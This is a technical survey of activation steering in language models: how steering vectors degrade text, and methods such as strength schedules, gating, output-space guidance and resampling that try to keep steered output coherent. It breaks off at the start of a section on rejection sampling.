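# Resampling and backtracking methods for keeping steered language-model output coherent

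## What activation steering does and how it damages text

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves as it generates text, without changing the model's weights. The user adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state to shift the output towards a chosen behaviour, such as being more cheerful, being more honest or using simpler wording. Strong steering often damages the text, making it repeat itself, drift off the question or turn into strings of loosely related words. Several kinds of methods aim to get the behaviour without the damage. Some steer less, or only at certain moments. Others generate several texts in parallel and copy the promising ones (resampling), or delete a bad stretch and generate it again (backtracking).

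### How the vector enters the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A sampling rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text.

Between the input and those probabilities lies a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position holds a vector of activations (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model), which the next layer reads and updates. Steering intervenes at one chosen layer and replaces the activation vector h with

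h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The later layers then process h' as usual. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

The standard recipe for v is a difference of means. The user runs two sets of examples through the model, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

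v = (mean of h over the positive examples) − (mean of h over the negative examples)

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), for instance, used five prompts that elicit a behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or a neutral reply, each paired with 20 questions. Bas and Novak recorded the activations for the resulting 200 examples per behaviour at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging should cancel random variation among the examples and leave the direction that separates the two sets. This method assumes that the model represents the behaviour roughly as a straight line in activation space.

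### What happens as the strength grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how next-token probabilities change with α. They work with a simplified model in which each concept owns its own group of tokens, each context belongs to a single concept, and a linear map turns the context's vector into token scores. They also assume that the model has learned its training probabilities exactly. For each token z they define a log-odds M(z): the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts, minus its average after the negative ones. Adding αv to the context's vector then adds αM(z) to the score of z, up to a constant that all tokens share. The steered probability of z in context c is therefore

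p_α(z | c) ∝ p(z | c) · exp(α M(z))

The derivative of log p_α(z | c) with respect to α equals M(z) minus the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probability. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so the average rises. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once the average exceeds it. The probability of nearly every token therefore rises and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, and their total probability approaches 1.

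There is therefore a useful range of steering strengths, in which target tokens become more likely but the distribution has not yet collapsed onto a handful of words. This range shifts with the context, so no single α suits every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that, for α near zero, the model's prediction loss rises by about α² times half the average variance of M, so even weak steering raises the loss slightly.

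Real transformers add a normalisation step before the output, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Once αv is much larger than everything else, the normalised vector depends on v alone. The prompt then no longer affects the output distribution, which stops changing as α grows, and the loss levels off. Experiments on eleven language models confirmed the predicted bumps, local α² curve and plateau. At a strength of 200, a vector for "joy" put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most probable next tokens. The theory covers only one next token at a time, but most problems with steered text develop over many tokens.

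### Why strong steering harms text

The layers above the steered one were trained on the activations that ordinary text produces. A large push moves the activations outside their usual region, so the upper layers have to compute from unfamiliar inputs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a quantitative account on this idea in *Why Steering Works*. For pairs of matched answers, one with the target concept and one with its opposite, they measured which answer the model favoured ("preference") and how much probability it gave to the pair as a whole ("utility", their stand-in for coherent, on-task text). Preference rises linearly with steering strength at first, then flattens. Utility peaks near zero strength and declines on both sides. A curve in which reliability decays as activations leave their usual region fits the utility data with an R² typically above 0.97. This fit is weaker support than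 it seems, because the curve has three adjustable parameters on each side of zero and would fit many smooth declines.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, almost surely, no prompt can produce a steered activation. Prompts are countable while activation vectors fill a continuum, so adding a steering vector practically never gives exactly the same activation as some prompt. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and it also applies to steering too weak to change a single word, so it does not explain why strong steering damages text and weak steering mostly does not.

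The damage depends on the vector's direction as well as on distance. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a tiny change to the vector changes the output greatly, and differently for each input. Only 1–5% of the squared length of a typical difference-of-means vector lies along them. Subtracting that part barely changes the vector's direction (cosine similarity above 0.974), yet the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 open-ended generation settings they tried. So some of the erratic behaviour comes from a small part of v that the user can remove before generation starts.

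The formula also applies the same push to every token, even where none is needed. Steering doesn't improve articles, names or words that already fit the behaviour, but it can change them for the worse. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) documents this in models that answer questions about images, where constant steering against hallucinated objects substantially changed the likelihood of many tokens unrelated to hallucination.

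Errors then compound. Each sampled token becomes context for the next, so an odd word makes further odd words more likely. The effect of steering also carries forward, since the model computes the activation at position i from earlier activations that already reflect the added αv, and steering then adds αv again. Researchers worried about compounding errors before steering existed, because models train on human text but must continue their own. If each token independently has probability e of being wrong, only (1 − e)^n of n-token texts contain no errors, which is 13% for e = 1% and n = 200. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this formula is too pessimistic, because errors are not independent and error rates sometimes fall later in a text.

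*VERS* (2026) provides direct evidence that the build-up of damage is avoidable. In a test on 120 mathematics questions, steering was used to stop a reasoning model from doubting itself, but only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer and on roughly 1% of tokens. Among the sixth to tenth paragraphs, 41.8% opened with doubt in the unsteered answers and 0.4% in the steered ones. The effect did not fade, repetition did not grow, and the steered activations left in memory barely altered later tokens. Accumulated damage seems to come mainly from steering at every token.

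### How researchers measure the damage

Coherence means how far a text is fluent, on topic and consistent with itself. No single number captures all of that.

**Perplexity** scores how surprising a text is to a language model, usually an unsteered one. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some papers instead report the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, but collapsed text can also score well because a phrase that repeats over and over becomes easy to predict.

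**Repetition** measures detect that case. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences, so lower values mean more repetition. Rep-3 tracks repeated three-word sequences and rises as the text degenerates. Long texts reuse more word pairs than short ones even when nothing is wrong, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length.

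**Judge ratings** come from a second language model that scores the text, and they depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 separately score the trait, coherence (logical consistency and fluency) and relevance to the question from 0 to 100. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, defined coherence for their judge as fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written answer to the wrong question can still score well. Coherence scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

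**KL divergence** measures how far the steered model's distribution q has moved from the base model's distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

KL(q‖p), the KL divergence of the steered model q from the base model p, is zero only when the two are identical, and it measures every change, including the one the user wanted. Averaged over steered texts, cross-entropy under the base model equals the steered model's own entropy plus KL(q‖p). A steered model that has grown monotonous has low entropy, so its text can have acceptable perplexity even when the model has moved far from the base model.

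### How large the damage is

Bas and Novak ran the broadest test, with 1,000 evaluation prompts for each of 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits, and personas such as a pirate and Marie Curie. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering, against about 88 for two models that were told in the prompt how to behave. Topical relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the prompted models. Steered answers often ignored the question and only displayed the behaviour.

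These averages cover all trials, so they may mix sensible strengths with excessive ones. The study also steered only one layer of one model, and one of its two prompting baselines was a much more capable model. The pattern across strengths is stronger evidence. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased, while the trait score rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength and then fell too. In the simplified theory, the target concept keeps becoming more probable as strength increases. The results probably differ because the theory measures the probability of single tokens, whereas a judge scores the whole answer and does not give high marks to disconnected pirate words.

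Summarisation allows a stricter test, because a summary can be checked against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised chat dialogues, news stories and scientific papers. They steered for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, at strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting. At lower strengths, the models invented facts that suited the steering vector. For example, Llama 3.2 1B summarised a story in which the airline Finnair backtracked under criticism over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the model wrote that Finnair had been praised for reassuring its passengers, a claim absent from its unsteered summary. At higher strengths, the models repeated words tied to the vector over and over.

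GPT-5 mini scored, from 0 to 1, 250 summaries steered towards simpler language to measure what the extra steering strength achieved.

| Steering strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
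| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Simplicity had stopped improving by a steering strength of 0.5, and stronger steering only reduced quality. Steering for toxicity worked much worse. The vector had little effect below a strength of about 2, probably because safety training resists the behaviour, and by that strength the summaries were already breaking down. Steering damaged larger models' summaries less throughout. Prompting barely affected quality but gave weaker control, at least in small models. Braun and colleagues got the best trade-off by combining a prompt with moderate steering.

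*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 2 2B's answers to ordinary instructions without steering and with steering away from toxicity at every token. Steering raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2 and rep-3 from 0.01 to 0.09, and lowered Distinct-2 from 0.91 to 0.68.

Other studies found less damage. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, reports mostly minor increases in perplexity, though changing the sampling rule did not reliably prevent the breakdowns that did occur. Herbster and colleagues used steering to restore honesty in Llama 3.3 70B after a malicious system prompt told it to deceive. They kept only settings that preserved at least 90% of normal coherence, and at those settings honesty rose to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. In longer conversations, however,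 the fixed steering made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies, a problem that single-answer tests had not revealed. A large model steered at a carefully chosen strength can stay coherent for one answer, but most uses require more than that.

### How unevenly steering works

A steering vector's average effect also hides wide variation between prompts. Azizi and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Daniel Tan and colleagues, report that a difference-of-means vector moves behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but their effects varied greatly from sample to sample and were often the opposite of what was intended. No prompt type clearly beat the others. Effectiveness also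 varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. In the 50-behaviour study, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. On impressions of public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. A vector can shift a manner of speaking, but it does not seem able to supply the biographical facts that an impression of someone like Marie Curie needs.

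It is unsettled whether users can predict when steering will fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of two-choice questions and found steering more reliable where the individual training differences point the same way, and where positive and negative examples separate well along the vector. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). Braun tested choices between two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak tested free text, so the null result is more relevant to open-ended generation.

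Because steering works unevenly across prompts, raising α for all of them doesn't solve the problem. An α high enough to produce the behaviour on the most resistant prompts ruins the answers to prompts where a lower α already worked, and it doesn't help where the vector points the wrong way. Users need more of the behaviour at the same coherence, without too much extra computation. Plain steering is hard to match on computation, since it adds only one vector addition per token to a process that involves billions of operations.

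## Steering less: strength schedules and gating

Steering less is the least compute-intensive way to keep the output coherent. A strength schedule varies the steering strength α with position in the text. A gate turns steering on only when a test on the prompt or the text so far shows that it is needed. With either method, the model generates the text only once, and most versions add only a comparison or one small calculation per token to plain steering.

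### Why constant strength is wasteful

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, treat the choice of schedule as a budgeting problem. Let α_t be the strength at step t, s_t the behaviour gained per unit of strength there, and c_t how easily the text suffers. For small pushes, the behaviour grows in proportion to α_t, while the damage, measured as KL divergence from the unsteered model, grows with its square. The user wants to

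minimise ½ Σ c_t α_t² subject to Σ s_t α_t ≥ E

where E is the amount of behaviour required. The best schedule sets α_t in proportion to s_t/c_t, so it steers hardest where a push achieves most for the damage it does. For the same damage, this schedule yields √(1 + CV²) times as much behaviour as a constant strength, where CV is the standard deviation of s_t/c_t divided by its mean (both weighted by c_t). If CV is 1, that is 41% more. If every step is equally useful, CV is 0 and constant strength is already optimal.

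Zhou and colleagues derived this for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in all positions over many steps. The steps differ greatly. In one small model, half of a text's topic had formed after 2% of the steps, while half of its sentiment took 23%. The same algebra works for models that write one token at a time, because the KL divergence of a whole text is also a sum over its tokens. In either case the user can't observe s_t and c_t directly, so every schedule and gate is a guess about where steering is worthwhile.

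### Steering only the start

Prefix Steering puts all the steering at the beginning. Counting the last token of the prompt as position 0, the rule is

α_t = α for t < k, and α_t = 0 afterwards

With k = 1, steering changes only the activation at the last prompt token, from which the model predicts its first word. The effect can persist after steering stops because later tokens still attend to the altered activation and the first words become context for the rest. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered that position on a request for drug-synthesis instructions, and the model opened with "Sorry" and continued refusing without further steering.

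They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If the rest of the context is fixed and an attention head's weights meet a mild condition, some shift of the last prompt token's activation makes that head produce exactly the output it would have produced if the user had added another token to the prompt. The shifted token has to receive the combined attention of the two tokens and contribute the weighted average of their values. The result covers one head at one layer, so it doesn't prove that a steered model behaves like a prompted one, but it makes it less surprising that shifting the prompt's activations can work like an instruction.

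Zhu and Zhu tested k = 1 and k = 5 on four models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion) and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text. They tuned layer and strength on 50 held-out examples, keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control of full steering and lost less accuracy. On OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer made refusals only modestly more reliable and lowered accuracy further. Steering only at the start affected even the answer format, although the model had to reason through the problem before it reached the answer.

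Steering one token was not always enough. Steering five gave stronger control, and in some settings steering throughout gave stronger control still. An ordinary instruction in the prompt also did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Steering did better than prompting on refusals and plain-text answers, the latter perhaps because these models tend to box their answers even when told not to. The quality measure was accuracy on multiple-choice and maths questions, which a model can retain while its prose gets worse, so the results are better evidence about capability than about coherence.

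In an older experiment from *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) asked Mistral 7B in English to name two types of desert biome, and steered it towards Italian at the first generation step only. The first token was "Due", Italian for "two", but the model continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Across languages, one-step steering almost never worked. Part of the difference is probably that "Sorry" commits a model to refusing, whereas "Due" can begin a sentence in either language. This can't explain the maths answers, because their opening words don't determine their format.

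A gentler schedule lets the strength fade. Scalena and colleagues lowered it in a straight line to zero over M tokens:

α_i = α_max · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

This preserved most of the effect of constant steering at lower perplexity. But when α_max was high, perplexity for formality and safety stayed well above that of a model prompted with examples. Zhu and Zhu compared linear and exponential fading with short prefixes on OLMo 3 7B. Fading sometimes gave more control, but didn't consistently improve control and accuracy together.

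### Steering a random share of tokens

Bernoulli sparse steering changes the activation at each token with probability p, without estimating which tokens matter. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Coin Flip Per Token* to reduce toxicity and to make neutral text fearful or sad. Their results for Gemma 2 2B depended heavily on the task.

| Share of tokens steered | Drop in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
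|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction from steering 87% of them, but only 43% of the increase in fear. Avoiding toxic words may need only occasional steering, while fear has to be built up throughout a passage.

Perplexity and repetition on the toxicity task rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, and were near their highest when every token was steered. This is the main evidence that sparse steering protects the text. But with every method, Eshraghi and colleagues also rescaled each steered activation to its original length, capped its component along the steering vector, and penalised repeated tokens. In a separate check, these safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third, so they account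 for much of the fluency.

The other complication is that α stayed fixed as p fell, so the curves compare more steering with less. A natural alternative is a weaker push at every token, which should work better under the budgeting argument. Steering half the tokens at strength 2α gives the same behaviour as steering all of them at α but does twice the damage, because there are half as many pushes and each does four times as much damage. That holds only for small pushes and equally useful tokens. Still, random gaps have no advantage in principle over turning α down, and the best α in these experiments did rise as p fell.

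The effect also depends on which tokens are steered. In a second version, one coin flip per text decided whether to steer the first 64 tokens or none. This raised the probability of fear by 0.092 with 26% of all tokens steered, compared with 0.055 when 29% were steered at random positions. For toxicity, steering at random positions did better at these shares, 0.193 against 0.108.

### Setting the strength from the model's own state

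Dynamic Activation Composition, the method Scalena and colleagues proposed, measures at each token how much difference steering would make. It runs as follows:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering and again at a strength of 2.
2. From each list, keep the most probable tokens up to a set cumulative probability, around 0.5. Pool the two groups and rescale both distributions over the pool.
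3. Set α to the KL divergence of the unsteered distribution from the steered one, with a maximum of 2, and generate the token at that strength.

Suppose the pool holds one English and one Italian word. If the unsteered probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and steering reverses them, the divergence is 1.76 and steering is applied at nearly full strength. Once the text is in Italian, the two distributions might be 0.5/0.5 and 0.4/0.6, which gives a strength of 0.02. In practice, the strength fell sharply after the first few tokens. When Scalena and colleagues steered for a language together with either unsafe or informal answers, the method gave the best balance of control and perplexity in most cases.

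The tests covered only Mistral 7B, and the method takes more compute than the other schedules because each token needs two trial passes through the model before the real one. The formula also gives a high strength whenever the divergence is large, whether steering makes the prediction better or worse, so a vector that produces nonsense in some context will still get a high strength there.

ACT (Adaptive Activation Steering) uses a probe instead, a small classifier that reads an activation h and outputs a probability p(h) that it belongs to the wanted kind. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, trained probes for truthfulness and set the strength to

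A · (1 − p(h) + β)

where A and β are constants chosen in advance. An activation that already looks truthful gets a small push and a doubtful one a large push.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-7B scored 23.1% on a measure that rewards answers that are both true and informative. The better of two versions of a standard fixed-strength method raised this to 29.9%, and ACT raised it to 42.3%. ACT also changed the model less, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.24, compared with 0.79 for the fixed-strength method. The improvement can't all be attributed to the strength rule, because ACT also uses several steering vectors, one for each cluster of similar falsehoods. In a smaller test, the model scored 39.5% with a few worked examples in the prompt and no steering, about the same as the 39.1% it scored with ACT. Combining the two raised the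 score to 46.6%.

### Keeping activations in their usual range

In-Distribution Steering caps α so that activations don't leave their usual region. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as wanted, and compress them to a few dimensions that retain about 40% of their variance. They then measure how far any activation lies from the centre of this cloud, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the cloud is narrow. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations fall. At each token and layer, the strength is

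the largest α for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

The method finds α by solving a quadratic equation, so it needs no search. If the line along v misses the cloud, the method picks the α that gives the point on the line closest to the cloud. It steers only at layers where v separates good from bad examples well.

Vogels and colleagues compared it on six models with fixed steering at strengths 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, an earlier adaptive rule that raises each activation's component along v to a preset level whenever it falls below it. Their behaviour score is the share of failing answers that steering corrected or, when negative, the share of good answers that it spoiled. The tasks were refusing requests, hallucinating and preferring immediate rewards. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

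| Method | Refusal: behaviour | Refusal: perplexity | Other two tasks: behaviour | Other two tasks: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 4.2 |
| MERA | −0.22 | 14.5 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, strength 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Fixed, strength 1.5 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 0.07 | 3.9 |

On refusal, a fixed strength of 1 did about as well as the limit, with lower perplexity. On the other two tasks, fixed steering barely worked, and both adaptive methods did much better with a small rise in perplexity. In-Distribution Steering stands out because it didn't collapse. MERA matched it on two tasks, but on the third, two Llama models lost every refusal they had previously given. MERA's preset level came from a spam-filtering dataset, so the collapse may reflect poor calibration more than a bad rule. But a user who has to recalibrate for each behaviour is in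 effect still tuning α by hand.

### Gating on the prompt

A schedule still steers every text. CAST (Conditional Activation Steering) first checks whether the prompt calls for steering. It compares the prompt's activations with a condition vector c, which points towards a type of prompt, such as harmful requests. If their cosine similarity passes a threshold θ, the gate opens. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplements the method, the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. If the gate has opened, CAST then steers every token the model generates, as *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) explains.

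CAST therefore protects coherence only on the prompts it leaves unsteered. It also relies on the gate selecting the right prompts to steer, and the original paper describes CAST's performance as highly sensitive to the settings. The user has to search for the layer to read, the similarity threshold, and whether to steer when similarity is above or below it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no gate with a learned transformation of the activations. On two mid-sized models, it moved the activations of malicious prompts towards refusal and left those of harmless prompts largely unaffected.

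### Gating on each token

Herbster and colleagues moved the test from the prompt to the token. Let v̂ be the steering vector scaled to length 1 and ρ the component of an activation along it. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies a boundary m. Tokens with ρ ≥ m stay untouched. For the rest, the two methods differ:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) adds (s − ρ)v̂, which moves the component to a fixed target s.
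- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α(m − ρ)v̂, which at α = 1 reflects the component to the other side of the boundary.

StMP barely moves a token just below the boundary, while StTP sends every failing token to the same place.

Herbster and colleagues tried both gates in the honesty test described earlier, where a malicious system prompt tells Llama 3.3 70B to deceive, and in a second test where the prompt tells it to be dismissive. The judge's scores for single answers, out of 100, were:

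| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |

For honesty, the gates made single answers no more coherent than fixed steering did, and StMP restored less of the trait. For compassion, the gates gained a few points of coherence but lost a few points of the trait. Gating helped more in longer conversations. In five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about compassion, StTP reduced the repetition that fixed steering causes, and StMP reduced it further. Coherence also declined over the ten turns under fixed steering, but not under either gate. Fixed steering lowered scores on all three general-ability benchmarks, and StMP preserved them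 best.

In one case, steering Llama towards honesty with StTP reduced the model's general ability because activations from neutral prompts fell near or below the boundary, and the gate treated ordinary text as dishonest. A boundary learned from honest and dishonest answers is a poor guide for classifying text that is neither.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, address this by training the gate on the unwanted behaviour against a separate control set of text that steering should leave alone. Their gate g(h) is a probability between 0 and 1, and the result is a blend:

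h' = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · (steered h)

A doubtful token is steered only partially, and this blending works with any steering method. The reported trade-off between toxicity and general performance is better than that of CAST, MERA or AlphaSteer.

Steering worked much less well when it was applied only to the model's answer and not to the prompt. In tests by Herbster and colleagues, fixed steering raised honesty to only 38 this way, compared with 75 when the prompt was steered too, and StTP raised it to 42 rather than 77. This fits with Prefix Steering, in which steering the last prompt token produces much of the effect.

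### A schedule and a gate on ten tokens

Suppose a user steers a hotel review towards cheerfulness and the model writes "The room was clean and the staff were lovely." The numbers in the table are invented. The component ρ is part of the activation from which the model predicts each token, measured just before any push to that activation. The schedule starts at 2 and fades linearly. The gates' boundary is m = 1, and StTP's target is s = 2. For simplicity, the three columns share text and components, although each method would change both.

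| Step | Token | ρ | Fading schedule | StTP | StMP (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | room | 0.4 | 1.78 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | was | 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | clean | 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | and | 1.3 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | the | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | staff | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | were | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | lovely | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
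| 10 | . | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 4, the activation is already almost cheerful enough. StMP pushes it by 0.2 and StTP by 1.1, while the schedule pushes by 1.33 regardless of the activation. At step 7, the text slips back below the boundary and both gates respond, while the schedule keeps fading. If damage grows with the square of each push, constant steering at 2 would do 40 units of damage over the ten tokens, compared with about 14 for the schedule, 11 for StTP and 5 for StMP. The gates do so little damage here because the text soon became cheerful by itself. Had ρ stayed at 0.2, StTP would have pushed by 1.8 every time and done 32 units of damage, not far below constant steering.

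### Guidance in output space

All of these rules act on activations. Guidance in output space instead changes the scores, or logits, that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The user obtains two extra sets of logits, one from a source that favours the behaviour and one from a source that doesn't, and adds their difference:

guided logits = base logits + γ · (favouring logits − opposing logits)

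The sources can be two models, as in DExperts (2021), which pairs a model trained on non-toxic text with one trained on toxic text. The sources can also be the same model under two prompts, such as "answer cheerfully" and a neutral instruction.

In the two-prompt version, the neutral prompt can be both the base and the opposing source. For example, "lovely" might have a probability of 10% and "fine" 20% under the neutral prompt, and 40% and 10% under the cheerful prompt. At γ = 0, "lovely" is half as likely as "fine". At γ = 1, the distribution is the same as under the cheerful prompt, and "lovely" is four times as likely. Each unit of γ multiplies the ratio by 8, so at γ = 2 "lovely" is 32 times as likely.

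The formula has the same exponential form as the simplified theory of activation steering, with γ in place of α, and it can fail in the same way. At high γ, a few words with extreme ratios dominate. Both sources may give these words very low probability, which makes the ratio mostly noise, so users often restrict the sum to reasonably probable tokens. Unlike a fixed vector, guidance has no effect where the two sources agree on the next token, as they usually will on the second half of a name, because their difference is then zero.

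The same schedules apply to γ, so a user can apply guidance to the first k tokens only, let it fade, or gate it. SIA, a 2026 method that Eshraghi and colleagues discuss, gates on uncertainty. It intervenes only where the model's next-token distribution is spread out, since a confident prediction offers little choice to influence. Its adjustment comes from a separately trained model rather than from the difference between two sources. Adjusting 20–80% of the tokens gave a better balance of alignment and efficiency than adjusting all of them. Restricting the intervention to early tokens worked about as well for safety, but not for helpfulness. This matches the pattern for activations, since a refusal depends on how the answer opens and helpfulness depends on the whole answer.

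Guidance takes more computation than a steering vector. The two-prompt version needs two passes through the model per token, and the two-model version runs three models side by side. Gating saves computation only if its test doesn't need the extra passes.

### What a lighter push can't repair

These methods all set how strongly to steer the next token, but they don't remove text that has already gone wrong. If the model in the hotel example had written "The room was clean clean clean", a gate could change the steering strength at the next step, but the repeated words would stay in the context and make another "clean" more likely. FASB combines a gate with backtracking, which deletes recent tokens and generates them again.

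Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, measured how much a bad context affects later output. For an art installation, they had Llama 3.2 3B continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* indefinitely from its own output. A judge model rated 82% of new passages as clean when the previous ten were clean, and 28% when all ten had degenerated. Constant steering away from degenerate text made no detectable difference. Testing each new passage with a probe and resampling those that failed raised the clean rate on contaminated contexts by 15 percentage points, and combining the probe with steering gave a similar gain. The setting is unusual and the model small, but the large drop suggests that preventing degeneration is much easier than continuing cleanly after it.

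## Defining the target and drawing until a sample passes

Steering less still requires the user to guess how strongly to steer at each token. The user can instead sample several texts from the base model, without changing its activations, and keep one that shows the behaviour. This first requires defining which texts are wanted and how often each should appear.

### The target distribution

A scorer φ takes a finished text x and returns a number, zero or higher, for how well x shows the behaviour. The simplest scorer is a test that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The target distribution σ multiplies the base model's probability for the text, p0(x), by the score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

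σ(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) · φ(x)

Z is the average score of the base model's texts, which for a pass-fail scorer is the pass rate. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with p0 as the prior and φ as the likelihood.

Many scorers are reward models trained on human preferences, and their output r can be negative. Setting φ(x) = exp(r(x)/λ) makes the score positive, and a smaller λ favours high rewards more strongly. σ is then the distribution q that maximises the average reward minus λ · KL(q‖p0). Developers typically fine-tune models towards the same objective, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

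The factor p0 protects fluency because texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. If a sensible cheerful review is a million times as probable under the base model as a string of cheerful words, and both pass, that ratio is the same under σ. With a pass-fail scorer, σ is the closest distribution to the base model among those whose samples always pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives the distance as KL(σ‖p0) = −log Z. At a pass rate of 2%, that is 3.9 nats for the whole text, however long it is, whereas steering at every token adds to the divergence at every token.

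This protection weakens as the behaviour gets rarer. If a share b of the base model's texts is garbled, garbled texts make up at most b/Z of the target, and they reach that limit if all of them pass. With b = 0.1%, the limit is 5% when Z = 2% and 50% when Z = 0.2%.

The base model's probability p0 is also an imperfect measure of fluency. It falls with every added token and, like perplexity, can favour a repeating loop over a good paragraph. When a sentence could continue in many equally good ways, each continuation has a low probability. For this reason, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) warn against judging partial texts by their probability in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. This affects sampling less than searching for the single most probable text, because the many good continuations can together hold most of the probability.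 But σ still has the base model's faults, and a weak scorer adds more. If φ only counts cheerful words, "lovely lovely lovely" gets the highest score and is rare only because its p0 is low.

### Rejection sampling of whole texts

Let M be the highest score that φ can give. Rejection sampling repeats three steps:

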